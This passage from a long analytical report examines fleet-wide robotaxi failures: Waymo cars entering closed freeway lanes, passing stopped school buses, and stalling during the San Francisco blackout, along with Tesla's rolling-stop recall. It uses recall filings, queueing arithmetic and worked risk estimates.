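Routing also determines how many cars arrive. If Waymo's shared map doesn't show that a ramp is closed, every car heading that way can still be routed there. The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, so the information existed before the first car got there. Other closures are harder to know about because, as Infobae points out, a sudden change makes the road differ from the map. Human drivers also follow navigation apps with out-of-date maps, but most will ignore the app when they see a closed ramp.

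Clustering alone doesn't prove that the software was at fault. A badly placed row of cones can lead one human driver after another into a closed lane, especially at night, when people follow the taillights in front of them. Separating the two explanations requires the number of human drivers who made the same mistake and the number of Waymo cars that passed the cones correctly. If eight Waymo cars came by and seven entered the lane, the software almost always fails at a place like that. If 700 came by and seven entered, it failed 1 percent of the time, and some small difference in position or traffic must have determined which cars went in. Waymo's June filing includes neither number.

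It also doesn't specify whether the five entries in Phoenix or the seven in the Bay Area happened at one closure or several. Seven entries at one closure would suggest something peculiar about that place, while seven entries at several closures on the same day would suggest that something had changed in the cars, such as a new software release or a new way of choosing routes. The Burlingame case is clearer because the DMV describes three cars in one closure.

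### After the first car

Waymo's filing doesn't mention any warning from the first car to the ones behind it. If the car sent one on May 18, there were still seven entries.

How much a warning could achieve depends mostly on its speed:

further entries = cars arriving per hour × share that enter × hours until the fleet avoids the place

Suppose twelve Waymo cars an hour reach a closure and half of them drive in. If it takes half an hour to steer the rest of the fleet away, three more cars will enter on average. If it takes five minutes, the average is half a car. These numbers are invented, but the fleet clearly has to be steered away much sooner than software can be repaired, which takes days or weeks. Cruise's engineers had to find out why their car had moved before they could correct its software, whereas blocking a ramp on the map only requires knowing that a car has gone wrong there.

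A company that runs its own fleet can close a stretch of road to all its cars at once, which no one can do for human drivers without sending a patrol car or putting up a barrier. A fleet whose cars all make the same errors could therefore still enter closed lanes less often than independent drivers do, provided that its cars also share warnings.

The first entry into a construction zone is hard to find out about. A car that doesn't recognize the zone has nothing to report, and the drive looks normal in its data. A car that detects the cones but gives priority to another hazard could report them. This difference is another reason the "and/or" in Waymo's explanation matters. The June update addressed part of the problem, since it was supposed to make a car detect that it might already be inside a zone.

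Passengers, road crews and police can also alert the company. Slade realized that something was wrong, and a passenger's call about roadworks could be enough for the company to close a ramp to its cars. Road crews and police are usually at the scene too, but they need a fast way to reach the company. On I-280, the Highway Patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker, and several officers used their own cars to block the robotaxi.

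Some of these alarms would be false. If the company closes a ramp to its cars by mistake, passengers face a detour of a few minutes, but a missed closure can send a car at freeway speed toward people on foot. The company can therefore act on weak evidence, as long as it reopens the road once someone has checked. If it can't tell whether the problem is confined to one place, it can suspend freeway driving in the city, or everywhere.

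Waymo took the broader measures in April, May and November. It is not clear from its June filing whether it also closed individual ramps within minutes of a car entering a closed lane. On November 9, three cars drove into closed lanes even though the company had already reduced its cars' exposure to closures. Avoiding known closures doesn't keep cars out of unknown ones. A ban on all freeway driving does, but it also gives up the freeway trips that would have gone well and moves them to city streets, where there are more pedestrians, so the net effect on safety is hard to judge.

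### No collisions so far

Waymo replied to the California order that the US 101 entries "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and it has reported none for any of the eleven autumn entries. According to Potter, a spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company described the November recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety. Waymo also points to its low overall crash rate, but that rate is averaged over hundreds of millions of miles, very few of which involve closed freeway lanes.

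The absence of collisions is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the eleven entries were independent trials, zero collisions would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of up to about 24 percent per entry. But they were probably not independent. If the three cars near Burlingame count as one trial and the three on November 9 as another, seven trials remain and the upper limit rises to about 35 percent. The true risk may be far lower, since a closed lane can run for miles with nobody in it, but eleven entries are too few to tell.

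The incidents were "isolated" in the sense that most of the entries occurred on a few days. If several cars come through one closure, however, they all pass the same crew, so the risk falls on a handful of people who are there for a whole shift and may not consider the incidents isolated. Infobae reports that the incidents renewed warnings from transport unions and road workers' associations, which point out that crews normally avoid accidents through visual contact with the driver.

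## Waymo and stopped school buses: repairing a whole fleet with one update

The best argument for using one decision rule across a fleet is that the company can correct it everywhere at once. A driver who gets a ticket for passing a stopped school bus may never do it again, but other drivers learn nothing from the ticket, and every year new drivers start with the same gaps in their knowledge. When a company corrects a shared rule after one car makes a mistake in Atlanta, the correction also improves cars in Phoenix that have never met the situation, and cars that haven't been built yet. The correction also stays in effect on every trip, whereas a human driver may forget a lesson or ignore it when late.

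Suppose a fleet meets some situation 100 times a week and mishandles it every time until an update fixes the error after four weeks. The fleet makes 400 errors and then none. Human drivers who mishandle 5 percent of the same encounters make five errors a week, so they reach 400 after 80 weeks and keep making more. On this view, even a severe shared error is a temporary problem. This holds only if somebody notices the error, the update removes it, and the update doesn't add another.

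### Nineteen passes on camera

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm on its left side. Passing the bus then is illegal in all 50 states. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

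On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

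Waymo cars had also illegally passed school buses in Austin. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch illegal passing. None of the bus drivers had reported a Waymo. The district found the passes only when the Atlanta case prompted it to review its video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The footage showed 19 passes between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14 (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

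The cameras may also be why most known cases come from Austin. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) points out that Waymo's cars could be passing stopped school buses unnoticed elsewhere. Waymo's own monitoring found one pass in September that had not led to a ticket, so the company did not depend entirely on outsiders to find these cases.

### The update that introduced the error

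Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, which was in wide use by mid-September. With the new method, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make room. The feature for making room already existed, but according to Waymo it caused this behavior only after the prediction method changed.

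Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the defect. The defect came from an improvement to a different part of the software, so an update can spread a new defect as efficiently as a correction.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in passes. On October 30 the company decided to release a correction ahead of its regular schedule, and it installed the new software in stages between November 5 and 17. The installation was complete 56 days after the first known event. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. A week after the last installation, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it planned a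 recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on December 10, when every car already had the update.

### After the repair

On November 20 the district complained that five of the 19 passes had occurred after November 5, when Waymo assured it that the updates were in place (Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025)). These five are weak evidence that the update didn't work, because they all happened by November 14, when some cars may not yet have received it.

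The later passes are more troubling. On December 1 a Waymo passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Early that month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Waymo cars passed stopped buses four more times between December 11 and January 12, and again on January 14.

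That makes six passes in the eight weeks after November 17, or 0.7 a week, against 1.5 a week before. Part of this drop probably reflects Thanksgiving and the winter break, which took up roughly three of the eight weeks. Per school week, the later rate is about 1.1. The numbers are also so small that, even if we ignore the holidays, chance alone would produce a drop this large about 8 percent of the time.

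The update may still have done what Waymo designed it to do. Waymo linked 12 tickets to the defect, all from September 25 or later. Austin alone had counted 19 passes by then, so at least seven either had another cause or were never traced. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, a count that begins three months before the faulty release. If the update removed every error of the kind Waymo had traced and none of the others, we would expect three to five more passes by mid-January, based on seven untraced passes in twelve and a half weeks. The actual number was six, which is close to that estimate.

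Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the problem. Waymo's recall describes one cause, a car that moves off because it seems to be blocking the bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers any case in which a car passes a bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so or is finishing, or that has its stop arm out. A company can fix that one cause completely and still have cars that pass buses for other reasons.

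### A wrong answer from Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, revealed one of those reasons. The board can recommend changes but not enforce them (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). It opened an investigation in January 2026 and published preliminary findings on March 3 (NTSB, 2026, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*).

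At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus facing the other way that had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

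The fix for the recalled defect did not apply here, because it dealt with cars that move off to make room for a bus. On January 12 the car had correctly stopped, then drove on because the agent wrongly answered no. The November release also included other improvements to how the cars behave around stopped school buses, which the recall report doesn't describe, but they did not keep this car stopped either. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered no. The video may have been unclear, or the agent may have misread the scene or the question.

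A wrong "no" is much more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children who are boarding, while a wrong "yes" keeps the car waiting until someone notices. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm a "no", or have the car stay stopped as long as its own sensors detect a stop arm. Either rule would sometimes hold up traffic behind a bus that has switched off its signals. The fleet also shares its remote staff. If the agents' screen makes the lights hard to see, an agent could give the same wrong answer to one car after another, and no change to the driving software would help.

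### Why a daily event is still difficult

Waymo's cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, according to Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, so these encounters aren't rare in the ordinary sense. But a school bus is harder for the software to handle than a red light.

The car has to recognize the bus and distinguish red flashing lights from the amber ones that warn of a stop. A flashing light is dark part of the time, so a single camera image is not enough. The stop arm may be out of sight for a car approaching from the right, like the one in Atlanta. Once the car has stopped, it must stay where it is, even if the lane ahead is empty and other drivers are going past. Kris Hafezizadeh, Austin ISD's transportation head, told School Transportation News that the Waymos treated the bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. Texas law requires drivers to remain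 stopped. A car that stops and then drives on has a different problem from one that never stops, and one update may not fix both.

Buses also differ. The January 12 bus was a Thomas Built with two stop arms, and the January 14 bus was an International on a special-needs route. The Atlanta bus had a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children walk where the driver can see them. Waymo and the district have been collecting data on different light patterns, which suggests that the software had trouble with some of them, though Waymo has not said so.

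States also differ on when oncoming drivers must stop for a school bus. Most exempt them if a median or barrier divides the road, but states disagree on whether a turn lane counts as a divider. The Austin street had a turn lane and no median or barrier. A fleet that operates in many states needs either local versions of the rule or one rule strict enough for all of them. The strict rule would sometimes stop a car where human drivers expect it to keep going, which can cause rear-end collisions. NHTSA has asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses differs by location.

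A repair can therefore easily miss variants of a failure. Engineers usually replay recorded failures in simulation and change the software until the failures disappear. This confirms that the car now stays stopped in those recordings, but the test includes a bus with different lights, an approach from a side street or a mistaken remote agent only if someone thought to add it. The parking lot test covered several makes of bus, but four hours on a closed site can't reproduce much of the traffic around a real stop.

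Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, suspects a broader cause, namely that Waymo is relying more on end-to-end learning. She told The Verge that the incidents have "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Waymo's recall report partly supports her, because a change in the prediction method caused the error. But the report does not establish that the new method was end-to-end, and the untraced passes could have older causes.

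### Compared with human drivers

Austin's school district police issued more than 7,000 tickets for passing school buses, 24 of them to Waymo by mid-January. Peña says the company is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled defect. Waymo received about 1 in 300 of the tickets, so its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 1 in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The ticket totals don't show that share, but NHTSA has asked how many times each Waymo has encountered a stopped school bus, which would help to estimate it.

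Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept getting them. If one decision rule counts as one driver, Waymo is an extreme repeat offender. But the comparison is not quite fair, because most people meet few stopped buses in a semester and would often avoid a second ticket even if they learned nothing from the first.

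Human drivers as a group can also improve. Hafezizadeh said that after the district installed the cameras, violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, and credited a decline in repeat offenders. That is a reduction of 30 to 40 percent, though thousands of violations a year remain.

### Where the case stands in late 2026

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It had closed its earlier investigation that same week, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Since Austin had counted 19 passes before then, NHTSA must either know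 of at least 20 later ones or be leaving out some of the early ones. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gives an expected length of 12 to 14 months for the NTSB's inquiry, so it should end in early 2027.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Part of that period was summer break, but at the 2025 rate of 1.5 a week, Austin's cameras would have recorded about 18 passes during the autumn term, between mid-August and early November. If the cameras were still running and Waymo was driving there at the same hours, zero is strong evidence that the cars have improved. Peña told a Senate hearing early in the year that Waymo was still developing fixes and had already added some to the software. Fleet-wide correction probably worked eventually, but it took more than one round of fixes, and the passes continued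 for months after Waymo had declared the first repair complete.

### Flooded roads: restricting where the cars drive

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected that the water might be too deep, but the car slowed down and kept going. (This is probably the San Antonio incident that Texas Public Radio dated to May.) Waymo acted the same day. According to its recall report to NHTSA, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This interim remedy reached all 3,791 recalled vehicles while the final one was still in development.

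The cars still had the same flaw. The difference is easiest to see in a formula:

expected failures = encounters × share of encounters that go wrong

Changing the decision rule lowers the share of flood encounters that go wrong, while restricting the cars' use lowers the number of encounters. A restriction can take effect within hours, as with closed freeway ramps, but a car that still meets a flood is as likely to drive into it as before. Restrictions also depend on knowing where the floods will be. If the controls keep cars away from nine floods in ten, and a stormy month brings ten times as many floods, the fleet will have as many failures as in an ordinary month without controls. In May, Waymo paused its service in Texas and Georgia, which suggests that the April controls were not enough for the weather there.

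School buses are much easier to predict than floods. In its November 2025 letter, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo to stop during school-run hours. Waymo refused Austin's demand. If its cars are safer near buses than human drivers, a halt could make children less safe, because passengers would switch to cars with human drivers. Waymo would also have lost more than eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours.

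Cummings thinks 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon would have been enough. Koopman accuses the company of gambling with children's lives: "They say they like the odds, but it is not their gamble to make." Waymo also had a less disruptive option. The district knows where and when its buses stop, so Waymo could have used its maps to route cars around those streets for a few minutes at a time, much as it later did for floods. Cars would still have met some buses, because buses run late and routes change, but the restriction would have reduced passes from every cause, including causes the engineers had not yet found.

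## The San Francisco blackout: one event that stopped many cars at once

A company can keep its cars away from school buses, which run on timetables, and from floods, which forecasters often predict. A blackout usually comes without warning and affects every car in the area. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reports, leaving nearly a third of the city dark. Traffic lights failed, and some Waymo cars stopped at them with their hazard lights blinking, a few in the middle of the intersection.

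The blackout was a common shock that affected human drivers too. But the Waymo cars also depended on one small group of remote staff, and that evening too many cars needed their help at the same time.

### A check that works for one car

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it can go, and it stays stopped until somebody answers. On the day of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later.

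When a single car requests a check at a broken signal, it waits only briefly, and a person looks at the scene before the car crosses in front of traffic that may not stop. In a blackout, each request also lengthens the wait for the cars behind it in the queue. A rule based only on one car's risk at one intersection doesn't account for this added delay.

Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services alongside the DMV. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers began to take longer. At about 5:55, the company suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

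### The queue

Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned companies about their remote staff for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven that responded refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so the request rates and answer times below are invented. The number of staff is real and comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports that about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

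Suppose each of 800 cars sends a request for human help once every four hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. That makes 200 requests an hour, enough to keep three or four people busy. If a blackout causes each car to send a request every ten minutes, the total rises to 4,800 an hour. Seventy people can answer 4,200, so the backlog grows by 600 an hour.

It doesn't keep growing at that pace, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new request. Let N be the number of cars, S the number of staff, T the minutes a car drives between an answer and its next request, and t the minutes an answer takes. Once the backlog has leveled off, S cars are getting an answer, S × T/t cars are driving, and the rest are waiting:

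cars waiting = N − S × (1 + T/t)

With the numbers above, 800 − 70 × 11 leaves 30 cars, each waiting about 26 seconds, which would be a nuisance at most. But the 2,200 cars outside the blackout also need help, and if each asks once every four hours, they occupy nine of the 70 people. The table shows the results for the remaining 61 people, and then for more frequent requests or slower answers.

| Staff free for the blackout | Minutes of driving between requests | Minutes per answer | Cars waiting | Average wait |
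|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 26 seconds |
| 61 | 10 | 1 | 129 | 2 minutes |
| 61 | 5 | 1 | 434 | 7 minutes |
| 61 | 10 | 2 | 434 | 14 minutes |

Having nine fewer assistants quadruples the number of waiting cars. If answers then take two minutes instead of one, more than half of the 800 cars are stopped. Slower answers are quite likely in a blackout, since assistants have to make sense of intersections full of stuck traffic. If they take requests in order of arrival, a blackout in San Francisco can also delay cars in Phoenix that need routine help, because all the cars wait in the same queue.

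A shortage of staff probably doesn't fully explain the stoppages on December 20. At a minute each, 70 people could check all 7,000 crossings in an hour and 40 minutes. The cars made those crossings over an afternoon and evening, and presumably made many of them without requesting a check. So either the requests came in a short burst, or many answers took far longer than a minute. Some cars may also have received an answer but been blocked by another car.

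### How many cars stopped

At a conference before the utilities commission on January 9, Waymo's representative Jack Stoddard said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". He cited trade secrets and would not say how many cars had stalled or when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company released some figures in its filing.

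At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops, an average of nearly two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo warns that the total includes stops with other causes, such as a congested merge, and that nobody can tell without expert review whether a car needed help each time.

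Some later accounts get these numbers wrong. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe a hearing that San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, held on March 2. Both report the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as were in the area. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, but SFCTA gives 63 as the number of cars that people had to retrieve by hand. SFCTA's version fits Waymo's filing better, because 4 percent of 1,593 is 64. Retrieved cars include some that had parked out of the way.

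The city still lacks the figures it needs most. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, and the count of stoppages doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop at the curb from an hour in front of a fire station. Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although its figures from February work out to about one person for every 43 cars.

### An ambulance behind a stopped car

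The best account of the consequences is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The agency found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A quarter of the 42 mentioned more than one vehicle. The agency considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

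An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo held it up. At about 5:40, another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for emergency services and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie was texting the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Elsewhere, a city transit vehicle was stuck behind a Waymo for 41 minutes.

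The hotline was a second bottleneck. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Only Waymo's Event Response Team, an even smaller US-based group that handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). When the team couldn't move a car, a roadside crew had to drive to it through the same gridlock.

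The blackout put stopped cars in the way of emergency vehicles on a day when the city needed more of those vehicles than usual. The 911 center received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 percent more, partly because people were stuck in elevators.

The city can't separate the disruption the cars caused from what the blackout would have caused without them. Most of the extra 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis. The company's hotline was overloaded during the blackout, but dispatchers had had trouble with it before. According to SFMTA, they called it five times without an effective response during an emergency on June 8, 2025, and the mayor had to text the company then too.

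### What went wrong

Koopman told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many requests at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. In the queue example, suspending service means reducing N before the backlog forms.

Early signs of trouble appeared at 2:20 p.m., when firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to spend time moving a Waymo out of the way. At about 3 p.m., dispatchers began calling the hotline, and Waymo started bringing some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At 4 p.m., the company told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city.

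Waymo's reasons for continuing service were sensible for a short outage. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the supervisors that the company wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and The Voice of San Francisco reported that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. But a late suspension takes time to help, because the cars still have to get through dark intersections to reach a depot and can send more requests on the way. SFMTA found that the reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

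Waymo says the confirmation checks date from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet, and the arithmetic supports this. If each car makes one request for every ten minutes of driving and each answer takes a minute, 200 cars need about 18 people to answer them, and 800 cars need about 73. If a blackout caught 1,600 cars with the same 61 people available, 929 cars would be waiting, about seven times as many as with 800 cars.

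Waymo has since set up an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks people trust the cars too little. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a cellular connection, but that regulators had required one, so "we set ourselves up for failure". That requirement doesn't fully explain the failure, because a car that must have a connection need not wait for permission at a dark signal, and Waymo describes the check as its own precaution. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact when the 5G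 network failed, whereas Waymo, in its filing, blames slow answers. Riggs makes a stronger case that the cars should handle such intersections with less human confirmation, which is roughly what Waymo has now arranged.

The update makes it less likely that many cars will stop at once, but more likely that an error will go uncorrected and repeat. Without the assistants' check, all the cars rely on the same judgment at every dark signal. If assistants used to catch one bad decision in 1,000 crossings (another invented figure), a day with 7,000 crossings would bring seven uncorrected ones. Dark intersections are also harder than ordinary four-way stops, because police officers direct traffic by hand at some of them. That situation led to one of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026.

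In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, and that this can cause "spiraling delays" beyond what a shortage of staff would produce. He noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. If ten cars are stopped in a line, answering any car but the first gets none of them moving. If two lines block each other, somebody has to work out which car to free first, which is difficult when the system handles each car separately.

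Smith calls this speculation, but it would help explain why 70 people fell so far behind when the total number of crossings was manageable. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems, which suggests it saw a weakness there too.

Smith also questions what should count as a safe stop. Under the industry's standard for driving automation, a "level 4" system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. A car arguably hasn't reached that condition if it merely pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, so Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for the condition. Other drivers can get around one such car, but several can block an intersection.

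These explanations are compatible, and any of the proposed changes would probably have shortened the queue on December 20. They would not all help in an earthquake, which is the case that worries Koopman and the city. If the phone network fails, S is zero however many people are on duty. A message that marks a region as blacked out can't reach the cars either, unless Waymo sends it before the connection breaks. The cars then need a rule for what to do when nobody answers, and whatever it is, hundreds of them will follow it at the same moment. (Koopman and Cummings want extra permit requirements for large fleets to cover such failures, according to Cyprus Mail.)

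### July 4, 2026

Six and a half months later, after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in and around the Presidio, a large park at the bridge's southern end, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", and traffic lights were not the main problem this time. In a letter quoted by KQED, the mayor wrote that driverless cars had stopped in travel lanes and blocked key streets, and that the gridlock had trapped transit shuttles.

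Several cars needed towing. Waymo said their batteries had died in traffic, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*. A common shock can also make cars fail together in this way, because cars stuck in the same jam for hours all use up their charge, and each one that runs out obstructs the others.

SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos at Lake and Arguello streets that waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it. Human drivers queued behind them far into the Presidio until, one by one, they realized the robotaxis weren't moving and overtook them.

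Waiting behind a stationary car is usually right, because that car is probably waiting for something too. Each car in the line presumably applied this rule to the one in front. Human drivers differ in how long they will wait. If each of ten drivers independently has a 10 percent chance of pulling out in any given minute, the chance that at least one does so within the first minute is 65 percent, and the rest can then follow. Ten cars with the same software wait about equally long, so the line can stand for a long time.

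It is unclear how much the remote staff contributed to the July gridlock. Many people in the area lost cell phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection can't get help. Even with a connection, he said, a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at the same time. The updates Waymo described after the blackout dealt mainly with dark signals and the handling of emergencies, and a car stuck behind another robotaxi needs a different fix.

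Waymo reacted earlier to the next large disruption. When heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on November 18, 2026, it paused its service at around 11 a.m. and said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked traffic at a flooded intersection, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Reducing the fleet left fewer cars to get stuck, but Waymo had a weather forecast for the storm and no comparable warning of the substation fire.

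## Tesla's rolling stops and traffic violations: a chosen rule in privately owned cars

Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to roll through stop signs, whereas Cruise did not intend its cars to drag a pedestrian and Waymo did not intend its cars to pass school buses. Tesla's cars also belonged to private owners, who had to supervise them.

Tesla sells two driver-assistance products. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles intersections, turns and city streets, but despite its name, a driver must supervise it.

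When they see nobody coming at an all-way stop, many drivers slow to walking pace instead of stopping, which is illegal in most states, as Green Car Reports points out. On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent a limited group of early FSD users an update that let their cars do the same.

Tesla described the rolling-stop function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The owner had to switch it on in the settings. The car then rolled through an all-way stop only if it was traveling below 5.6 miles per hour, visibility was sufficient, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise it came to a complete stop.

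Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. All 53,822 recalled cars had the defect, although the function was working as Tesla had designed it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from it. An update in early February disabled the function.

### One driver's habit and a company's rule

Suppose a car meets two suitable all-way stops a day, and rolling through one adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash. (Both numbers are invented.) A driver who always rolls would cause an extra crash about once in 13,700 years, so the habit seems harmless to that driver. The 53,822 recalled cars would have about four extra crashes a year, and the 2.9 million cars that had FSD by 2025 would have about 210.

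The same number of human drivers with the same habit would also cause 210 crashes, and the benefits add up too. If each rolling stop saves two seconds, the drivers of 2.9 million cars save more than a million hours a year. The size of the fleet therefore doesn't determine whether the rule is good, but it changes who makes the choice. A company that installs the rule accepts 210 crashes in exchange for a million hours, even if it never does the calculation, whereas no single driver makes that decision.

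The software's choice is also more uniform than human drivers' choices. Some people never roll through stop signs, others do so only on streets they know, and a person who nearly hits a cyclist may give up the habit. The software would have rolled through whenever its conditions were met, in every car with the setting on, until Tesla changed it. No one has eliminated the habit among human drivers, but regulators can examine a written rule and have it removed in a few weeks.

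A weakness of Tesla's rule was that it relied on the software to detect anyone nearby. If the cameras missed a pedestrian, the car could treat the intersection as empty and roll through. A full stop would have given the software more time to detect the pedestrian, and the pedestrian a chance to see what the car was doing. The low speed limited the danger, since a car at 5.6 miles per hour can brake to a stop within a few feet, but it still has to detect something first.

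### Imitating ordinary drivers

Tesla's conditions were stricter than the ones many people follow. A human driver may roll through a stop sign faster than 5.6 miles per hour, or with a pedestrian waiting on the corner. A fleet that rolled only under Tesla's conditions could have been safer at stop signs than the average driver, even though it broke the law more consistently.

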